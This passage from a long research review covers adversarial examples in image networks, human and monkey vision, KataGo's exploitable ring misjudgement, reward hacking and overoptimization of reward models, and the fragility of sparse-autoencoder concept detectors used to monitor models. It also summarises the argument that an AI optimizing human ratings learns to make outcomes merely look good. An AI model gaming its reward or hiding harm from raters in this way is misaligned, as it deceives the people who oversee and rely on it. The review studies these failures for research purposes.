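| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, average class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP on small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP on full-size images, "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

As a control, Salvatore and colleagues gave CLIP a caption made of random letters. The images that matched it filled about as many dimensions as those that matched real captions, and all of them looked like noise. The dimension of CLIP's manifolds therefore depends little on what the captions mean.

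Another method uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours to give a lower limit on the dimension. This limit was at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between these manifolds and human concepts causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" manifold fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. On this view, the concept itself is wrong because it includes a vast number of images that no person would call a cat. But superposition could produce the same mismatch if static activates many features that each add a little to the "cat" reading.

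Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random static was further from those manifolds. In one of the most robust networks, the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and a person could recognise the animals in some of them. Samples from high-dimensional manifolds looked like noise. This is the best evidence that lower-dimensional manifolds correspond to more human-like concepts. However, the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those of photographs barely better than chance.

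### Does high dimension cause fragility?

The figure of 3,060 depends heavily on where the search starts. A million images of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and a small change is enough to make an ordinary network classify static as a cat, so the samples are still mostly static. If the search started from photographs of dogs, it should produce images that still look like dogs, with a participation ratio near 10. The experiment shows that static is very close to every class, which is another form of adversarial vulnerability and not an independent explanation of it.

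The same problem affects the comparison of the 18 networks. Small changes to the input affect a robust network less, so the search has to move further from the static before it reaches 90% confidence. The samples then have more in common with one another and keep less of the original randomness, which lowers the participation ratio. Some correlation between robustness and low dimension would therefore appear even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

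The 90% confidence threshold may add to the effect. Robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence in the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, so their manifolds exclude typical photographs of the class. Ordinary networks often have at least 95% confidence, so their manifolds include them. For CLIP, the threshold was a matching score of 0.6, although photographs score about 0.3 with a simple caption and images of static score about 0.25. A threshold based on each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

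A network can also become much more robust while its manifolds stay large. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog". None of the networks was trained specifically to have smaller manifolds, so adversarial training could have changed both dimension and robustness without one causing the other.

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a calculation. The squared distance between two random images averages 512, because each of their 3,072 values adds an average of 1/6. Letting one image move freely in d directions reduces this by up to d/6. They model a manifold as an ellipsoid and find that its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 when it has few dimensions to about 50 when it extends in all 3,072. But a squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, four times the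 longest perturbation allowed by the usual limit of 8/255 per value, so high dimension does not bring the manifold close enough to explain adversarial examples.

A high-dimensional class is not necessarily fragile. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, a network with six classes and six hidden values assigns about a sixth of all possible inputs to each class, and each class extends in every available dimension. The network has no adversarial examples because its classes match the correct ones. Fragility depends on how the network's boundaries differ from the intended ones, and dimension is only a rough measure of that difference.

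*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with two of the same authors, found a trend in the opposite direction. Its search started from a photograph of another class and could move in only a few random directions. The fewer directions needed to reach a class, the more dimensions that class must fill. For CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 directions were enough, so each class had more than 3,000 dimensions. This supports the claim that the manifolds are large, and it doesn't rely on the spread of samples made from static.

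However, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional classes coped better with random noise, blur and other common corruptions. Dimension was also higher with more training data and in wider networks, while training on random labels lowered it. Resistance to noise is different from resistance to attack, so both trends could be real, but then low dimension would not be a general sign that a network has learned better concepts.

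The human side of the comparison is the least certain. Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of photographs of cats, not of everything people would call a cat. Suppose a photograph of a cat fills a quarter of an ImageNet-sized picture and random static fills the rest. People would still see the cat, although 112,896 of the picture's 150,528 values could be anything. By a rough estimate, a set of such pictures would have a participation ratio of several hundred, compared with about 20 for ordinary photographs. People also recognise cats in drawings, in silhouettes and through a dirty window. To measure the human concept in the same way as the network's, researchers would have to ask people about images very unlike those in any collection of photographs.

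## Comparisons with human and animal vision

If adversarial perturbations change variables that networks use and human vision does not, they should not affect what people see. Researchers have tested this by showing perturbed images to people, and have looked in a monkey's brain for fragility similar to that of networks.

### Small effects on what people see

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people each photograph for only 63 to 71 milliseconds. A burst of high-contrast patterns followed, and the participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The adversarial perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255, enough for people to notice. The researchers designed them to fool ten networks at once, some of which had a filter that blurred the outer parts of the picture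 as the eye does.

A change of this size could make any picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down as a control. The flipped perturbation has the same contrast and texture, but it changed the test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most participants were less accurate when the perturbation was the right way up, including 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and group sizes, in which the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

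In another condition, neither label was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the perturbation's target more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than degrade the image. With unlimited time, people generally gave the original answer. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may make people more robust. They also acknowledge that people may have weaknesses that attacks on networks don't reveal.

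Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, for example, one version of a photograph of an omelette was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People's answers to the same pair depended on which class the question named, so they were not simply choosing the clearer picture.

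When the perturbations changed each value by at most 2 steps, people's choices matched them on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. The choices of a network not used to make the perturbations matched them on 85.3%. The human effect is reliable but tiny, and the design is unusually good at detecting it because both pictures have the same visible content, so even a very faint pattern can tip the choice. When people classified single images instead, they made few errors even at 16 steps, so they are sensitive to these patterns but don't rely on them.

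### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, drew a much stronger conclusion about the similarity between people and networks. In eight experiments with 1,800 people, they showed images that had fooled networks and usually asked participants to guess the network's label. Many of the images were "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, rather than slightly altered photographs. For example, AlexNet labeled a golden blob as a bagel.

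The results depend heavily on how we count agreement. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed their data and calculated how often people gave the network's answer.

| Images and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
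|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, 2 labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small visible patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so a person with two matches scores above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of participants would count as agreeing with the network under this method even if they were blindfolded. No participant matched the network on even half of the images.

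They also showed that people's agreement with the network depends on which labels they are offered. The network labelled one image, which contains a bright orange curve, a volcano. When the other three options were random, people chose the network's label for such images 49.8% of the time. When the other options also fitted the visible features, such as "lighter" or "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. For new static images that Dujmović and colleagues made to fool two ImageNet networks, agreement was no better than chance. People apparently used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, whereas the network chose among a thousand labels with over 99% confidence.

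These experiments provide weaker evidence than the side-by-side comparisons do about whether people respond to the same patterns in adversarial perturbations as models, because a fooling image has no original content for a perturbation to overcome, and a visible patch may look like a small picture of the target.

### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people much more than those made with ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers. When a perturbation was designed to produce a particular category, people chose that category about 60%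 of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had little effect.

A budget of 30 is large by the standards of most attacks. Changing every one of an image's 150,528 values by 8 steps out of 255 moves the image a distance of only about 12. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that an attacker with a budget above about 20 can change people's answers by pasting in another object. A rough calculation supports this. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a distance of 30 is enough to replace about 5% of one, a patch of about 52 by 52 pixels, with part of the other.

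The size of the changes alone doesn't explain the effect. Gaziv and colleagues also blended each image with a photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, and this did not make people choose the target. The robust network must have produced changes that people could interpret.

The effect hardly varied with viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste alone does not explain it. If a changed picture of a dog now looks like a cat to most people, it is doubtful that "dog" is still the right answer, and the picture may no longer be an adversarial example in the usual sense. The experiment shows that the robust network uses some of the same features as people, but it is weaker evidence that people are fragile in the way ordinary networks are.

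The ordinary network's perturbations had almost no effect, which seems to conflict with Veerabadran and colleagues' finding that even their smallest perturbations, with an ℓ2 length of at most about 3.5, biased people. The difference may arise because their perturbations had to fool several networks at once, and patterns that only one network uses may not affect people. Their participants could also compare two versions of the same picture, which may have made the effect easier to detect.

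### Different images that a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples show that a network is too sensitive to some changes, but it can also be too insensitive to others. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this with model metamers, different inputs that produce nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network. They started from noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage as a natural image. All later stages then matched too, including the network's answer.

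If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore when they recognise objects, people would recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. People often recognised metamers from early stages, but they did little better than guessing on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to recognise spoken words had the same problem.

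The weights (−9, 10) from the two-input case have both faults. They give an output of 1 for (1, 1) and also for (−9, −8), since 81 − 80 = 1. The second input is a metamer of the first, although both its values are strongly negative. The weights (1, 0) are robust to any change smaller than 1 per input, but they also give the same output for (1, 1) and (1, −5). A robust model can therefore still be insensitive to differences that matter to people. Feather and colleagues found that a network's vulnerability to attack is distinct from how recognisable its metamers are.

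How well other networks recognised a network's metamers was a good predictor of how well people did. When people couldn't recognise a metamer, other networks usually couldn't either. This suggests that the training data leave some variables undetermined and that each network fills them in differently. If the networks had all learned the same non-human concept, they should have recognised one another's metamers even when people couldn't.

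Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for the same kind of disagreement in four of the most robust ImageNet networks. They searched an image generator's inputs to find pictures that two networks confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched a participant's choice at least 85% of the time.

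The four scores had to average about 50%, because the two networks being compared always disagreed and each human answer matched exactly one of them. One network could still have scored much higher than the rest. In a simulation where people's answers followed one network's predictions, that network scored at least 85.5%. The scores near 50% therefore show only that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others.

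The tests on 17 other robust networks are more informative because these networks were not used to make the pictures. On average they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. This is limited evidence against a link, since all 17 ranked near the top for robustness and the study included no ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested ordinary networks against robust ones on small images, in which people tended to agree with the robust ones. Adversarial training may bring a network's judgements closer to people's without fully matching them, because it constrains the network's answers only near the training images.

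### Fragile neurons and stable percepts

Guo and colleagues tested whether brain cells are also vulnerable to small, targeted changes to images. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps it recognise objects. They could not calculate gradients through the brain, so they fitted a network to the recordings, used it to make adversarial images and showed these to the monkey. They repeated this over six days, refitting the network to the new responses each time.

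The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the output of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. Pictures of dogs perturbed by an ℓ2 distance of 2.5 drove one site as strongly as its preferred category of image did. In a separate test, people could tell whether a perturbation of length 1 was present only 51% of the time, with chance at 50%. The sites may be even more sensitive than these results suggest, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them.

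Guo and colleagues ask how vision can seem so robust if its parts are this sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that this is a paradox only if a few neurons determine which object the monkey sees. If many neurons contribute, disturbing one may not matter. Suppose the brain recognised a dog from the average activity of 100 neurons, and an attack raised one neuron's activity by 3 units without affecting the others. The average would rise by only 0.03. Each perturbation in the experiment targeted a single site, and nobody tested whether the monkey misidentified the object.

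Even if individual neurons are robust, perception might not be. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the attack changes each weak input only slightly but still reverses the sign of their average. An attack on many neurons at once could have the same effect in a brain, so the recordings don't show whether monkeys' perception is as robust as it seems. Guo and colleagues suggest testing this with attacks aimed at behaviour.

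### Does more human-like vision make a network robust?

If non-human variables cause adversarial examples, making a network see more like a person should make it more robust. The broadest comparison is in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, where Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) measured 144 networks on 105 tests of their resemblance to biological vision and their performance on visual tasks. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack at budgets of up to 1/255.

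A network's average similarity to biological vision was a poor predictor of its robustness. At the smallest perturbation budget, its average match with brain recordings accounted for 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, and its average match with human behaviour accounted for 6%. At 1/255 the figures were 3% and zero, and neither relationship was statistically significant. Some individual tests predicted robustness better, particularly those that measure responses to texture or a preference for shape over texture. Scores on other tests were negatively correlated with robustness.

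These are correlations among networks that differ in many ways. Some of the 144 networks had adversarial training, which could change both their robustness and their use of texture. With 105 tests, we would also expect about five to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Hoak and colleagues suggest training networks to do better on the most promising tests, which would show whether the relationship is causal.

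Several groups have changed networks to make them more like brains. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) aligned networks with recordings from monkey IT cortex, and reported that this improved both adversarial robustness and agreement with human behaviour. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used recordings from mice for a similar purpose. Such experiments are better evidence that brain-like responses cause robustness than comparisons of existing networks are. They still don't show that the networks acquired human concepts, because training on recordings could also make the networks' responses smoother. Training on the same recordings with the images shuffled would help to separate the two explanations.

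Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used people's similarity judgements to improve networks' representations. This is closer to teaching human concepts directly, but better representations do not necessarily make a network resistant to attack. Hoak and colleagues note that more human-like networks do better on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult but unaltered photographs. Because the photographs are unaltered, success on them is not evidence of resistance to an attacker.

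An earlier design by Dapello and colleagues put a simulation of the first stage of visual cortex in front of an ordinary network. Hoak and colleagues excluded seven networks of this kind from their comparison because AutoAttack could not evaluate them properly. They suspect that weak attacks had exaggerated the networks' robustness, as happened with several Bayesian and diffusion-based defences.

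Robustness can also come from variability in neural responses, which has little to do with concepts. Biological neurons respond slightly differently each time they receive the same input. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding similar noise to networks makes them less vulnerable to adversarial examples, for both images and sounds. The noise makes their responses to clean and perturbed inputs overlap, which masks small perturbations. This robustness trades off against accuracy on clean inputs. The internal geometry of these noisy networks differs from that of adversarially trained ones, which suggests that networks can become robust in more than one way.

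The reverse experiment is to make a network robust and see whether it becomes more human-like. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that it does in some respects. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer than ordinary ones to recordings from two areas of monkey visual cortex. They had also become less similar to ordinary networks, so adversarial training had changed their representations without making them more like the monkey's. Feather and colleagues found that some changes to networks made their metamers easier for people to recognise without making the networks more robust.

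### Different variables or different weights

Veerabadran and colleagues found that at least some adversarial perturbations influence people in the same direction as networks. This contradicts a strict version of the latent-variable account, in which the perturbations work entirely through variables that play no part in human vision. A more defensible version is that people and networks share some of these variables but weight them very differently.

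The example by Tsipras and colleagues shows how much weights alone can matter. Its best classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 136a, where x₁ is the strong input and a is the average of the weak ones. For a typical positive input, x₁ is 1 and a is 0.02. An attack that lowers a to −0.02 changes the score from 3.7 to −1.7, which makes the classifier wrong. For an observer who used x₁ + 10a, the same attack would lower the score from 1.2 to 0.8, and the answer would still be right. But this observer would choose between two inputs with the same x₁ by their values of a. People could similarly show a small bias in side-by-side comparisons while hardly ever misclassifying a single picture.

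Zhou and Firestone offer another reason to doubt that the variables themselves are foreign. People may fail to notice a perturbation because of the limits of their eyes, not because of how they recognise objects. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary screen. The invisible ripple in cats' fur is similar, because people with sharper eyes might well come to use it.

Dujmović and colleagues reply that some attacks fool networks by changing an object's colour or pose, which people can easily see. The perturbations in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment were also visible, and people with enough time still generally gave the original answer. Limited eyesight can't explain why people give so little weight to perturbations they can see, though it may explain why they miss the smallest ones.

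## Go programs, reward models and the match with intended concepts

People decide what counts as a cat, so when a network labels a picture differently than they do, it can be hard to call either label wrong. The board game Go is a clearer test because its rules determine who wins. If a program misjudges a position, we can show the mistake without relying on human judgment.

### A superhuman program that misjudges rings

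In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty. Much of the skill lies in judging which groups are alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture them.

KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

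Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). This attacker could check how KataGo's network evaluated any position but not see its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The trick worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

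Wang and colleagues then trained an attacker against the patched version, and this attacker found a much more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small living group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until a move or so before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo had 10 million visits per move and the attacker had 600. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by playing good Go.

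Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional player unbeatable.

### Two ways to count liberties

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack. At each layer, KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between nearby points. An easy way for it to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from each stone to its neighbour, adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

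Suppose 20 stones in a line have one liberty each. Every stone receives a count from both sides, adds its own liberty and gets the correct total of 20. If the same 20 stones form a ring, the messages keep circulating and add the same liberties again. After 30 layers, each stone's count would be 61, with 30 from each direction and one of its own, so a ring about to be captured would look safe.

Wu's main evidence is that editing the position to break the ring usually removes the error, even when the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one. The network's activity differed sharply in a few channels of one layer, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels.

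This looks like a wrong version of an intended concept rather than sensitivity to tiny noise. The attack uses only visible, legal moves, and a person can describe the weakness in a sentence and exploit it. The faulty count matches the correct one on lines and branching groups but not on large rings, much as a wet doormat is a reliable sign of rain unless someone pours water on it.

The alternative explanation is that KataGo had seen too few rings. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Both explanations could be right, since rarity would explain why training never corrected the faulty count. But they imply different results when KataGo trains on rings. If it only lacked examples, practice with some rings should help it with others.

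### What defensive training achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network.

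| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no ring training | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
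| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence is the best test of the rarity explanation. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, so rings were no longer rare. It learned to beat the attackers it had met but still lost to new ones, which differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the shapes inside it. A human player handles such changes easily. We would expect this result if KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings without learning to count correctly. But the attackers were closely related, and KataGo might have learned more from a more varied set.

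The defences also helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, the new ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

The vision transformer also misjudges rings, which weakens part of Wu's explanation, because a transformer can relate distant points directly without having to pass messages from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

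In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. This attack doesn't involve rings, so correcting its count of liberties would not have made KataGo robust.

The explainer's author had been certain that Go programs would robustly learn something as basic as liberties, and treats their failure as evidence against the idea that capable learners converge on the same natural concepts. Wu replied that the correct count is more elegant mathematically, but the faulty one is easier to compute because it needs no record of which stones it has already counted. So even if a concept is natural, a learner may instead learn an approximation that is easier to compute and almost always gives the same answer.

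### Optimizing a stand-in for human preferences

A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Developers train language models to produce answers that score highly. The intended concept is something like "an answer that people would endorse on reflection", but answers can score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model.

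Suppose a reward model scores answers perfectly, except that it gives a huge bonus to any answer containing an odd phrase. One answer in 1,000 contains the phrase, and all such answers are worthless. If we generate ten answers and keep the one with the highest score, the phrase will appear in the batch only about 1% of the time, so the winner will usually be good. If we generate 10,000, the phrase will almost certainly appear, and the winner will be worthless. Optimizing harder therefore improves the chosen answer at first and then makes it worse, even though its score keeps rising.

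Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its preference labels and optimized against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

How far optimization can safely go depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

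gain in true quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. K measures how far optimization has moved the distribution of answers from where it started. Keeping the best of 8,192 answers gives a K of about 8. Once K exceeds the logarithm on the right, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

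Because of the logarithm, extra data help very slowly. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, which raises √(log M) by only 40%. For their smallest reward model, a straight-line fit to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain. A fit to log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but a fit to √M was much worse, at 80.3%. Since the gold model supplied the preferences, the experiment doesn't show how much data it takes to learn what people want.

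Optimizing an imperfect score does not always make performance worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score is an error but leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors matter when they favour answers that optimization can find. In one case it describes, a change to a prompt raised a system's score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, but the system got no more precise at identifying defects.

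In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for text that would score highly with the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2, a public test. Two versions of the search produced gibberish that averaged 33.64 and 43.78, while reference answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.48. Random strings averaged −3.42, so text does not score highly just because it is unfamiliar.

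The reward model was trained on people's comparisons of readable answers, which give little information about how gibberish should score. This looks like an unidentified variable, and the case resembles that of image networks that confidently classify static as a cat. But the search did not keep the text close to ordinary language, which developers usually try to do when they train a language model, so the result shows what text the reward model scores highly, not what normal training would produce.

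Other errors come from features that usually predict quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wrong answer to a maths question that scored higher than 99.8% of the answers tested. It was long and went step by step, as good answers often do. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that many reward models rank answers much less accurately after rewording or other changes, sometimes worse than chance. Unlike the ring training in Go, training on paraphrases also made a reward model more robust to other kinds of change.

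Collecting new human feedback on the optimized answers can correct some of these errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeating this slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the one before.

### Do concept detectors keep their meaning?

Researchers often try to read a model's concepts directly from the features that sparse autoencoders learn, instead of inferring them from the model's mistakes. A feature that really stands for "business news" should stay active when someone rewords a headline.

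In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed one token (a word or part of a word) in short texts given to language models. With the most damaging changes, only about 20% to 30% of the sparse autoencoder's most active features stayed the same. But a simple classifier applied to the language model's own activity could still identify the general topic or sentiment, and its rate of missed detections rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

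The detector therefore seems to have changed much more than the model did. However, one badly chosen word can change the meaning of a ten-word headline without changing the output of a broad topic classifier. Li and colleagues' synonym test avoids most of this problem. When they replaced one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the individual features they selected switched on or off. Ordinary rewording is therefore much less harmful than an attack, though it still changes the overall description.

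Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, traced part of this instability to autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features, where a feature just above the cutoff can drop out after a tiny change. A paraphrase switched off 94.1% of the features close to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Raising k from 32 to 128 made the description of the activity more accurate, but it made rare features less likely to survive a paraphrase (49.7%, down from 64.5%). Training the autoencoder to keep its ranking stable under paraphrase recovered about nine percentage points. Some of the losses may be correct, because a rare feature may stand for a particular word that the paraphrase removed.

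*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) goes further and argues that many such failures come more from how we interpret the features than from the language model. A model might represent colours as positions on a curved surface, with each feature covering one patch of it. A slightly different shade of blue could then activate a different feature even though the model's concept of colour had not changed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds that how much the set of active features changes does not match how much people think the meaning has changed. Developers who use these features to monitor a model therefore need to test the monitor's robustness separately from the model's.

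### When does a mismatch matter?

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that what people value depends on latent variables in their own model of the world. Suppose an AI shows us photographs from two possible worlds and asks which we prefer. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that the photographs barely show. We care about the people, and the photographs are only evidence about them, so we might rate the two worlds equally even though we would strongly prefer the one without the genocide.

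To act on our values, an AI needs a variable in its own model that matches the one we care about. If it optimizes our ratings instead, it will learn to make outcomes look good to us. *the pointers problem distilled* says that such an AI would treat suffering as acceptable whenever people cannot see it.

This is another problem, and making the reward model more robust cannot solve it. A reward model that scores gibberish highly fails to predict people's judgements, and better training might fix that. But even a reward model that predicted every judgement perfectly would rate the two worlds equally, because the people judging them mistakenly did so.

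The philosopher Cameron Buckner is more willing to accept non-human concepts. *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (Buckner, 2020) reviews evidence that networks detect features that are useful for prediction but that people cannot interpret. The longer version, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that scientists already use deep networks to detect planets around other stars and to predict how proteins fold. If a network finds a real pattern in proteins that people cannot perceive, we would lose a discovery by rejecting it for that reason.

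Buckner asks how to tell such patterns from artefacts, which come from the way the network processes its data. Even an artefact can be useful. For example, bright stars appear with spikes in many telescope photographs because of the telescope's supports. The spikes help astronomers identify bright stars, but they aren't part of the stars, and a telescope with different supports would produce different spikes.

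Wentworth and Buckner can both be right because they consider different uses of a model. A biologist can check a predicted protein structure in a laboratory, so it matters little whether the network's variables match human concepts. Someone who asks an AI to reduce suffering needs its concept of suffering to match the human one. Buckner's defence doesn't cover KataGo's faulty count, which is wrong under the rules of Go.

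### What an adversarial example can prove

If we agree on the correct answer for an altered input, one failure proves that the model's rule differs from the intended concept, but we can't tell from it how often the two differ. If Wu is right, KataGo's count gives the correct answer in more than 99.9% of games.

We also can't tell from one failure what the model is tracking instead. The variable might be an artefact, a useful pattern that people cannot see, or the right concept stored with too much interference. The fault could even be in a detector that we attached to the model. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change one suspected cause at a time. Wu did this by breaking the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded, and we learn far more about KataGo's concept from that experiment than we would from another lost game.

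A model can have the wrong concept even if it has no known failures. Go players, including professionals, had played against KataGo and used it to analyse their games since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its misjudgement of rings before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

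## Trials of robustness training

Adversarial training makes the search for weaknesses part of training, as KataGo's nine-round defence did. It is one of many defences, and each tests an explanation of why adversarial examples exist, because a correct explanation should let us predict which changes to training will remove them.

### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues write the goal as one problem nested inside another:

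min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget ε that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find the weights θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data.

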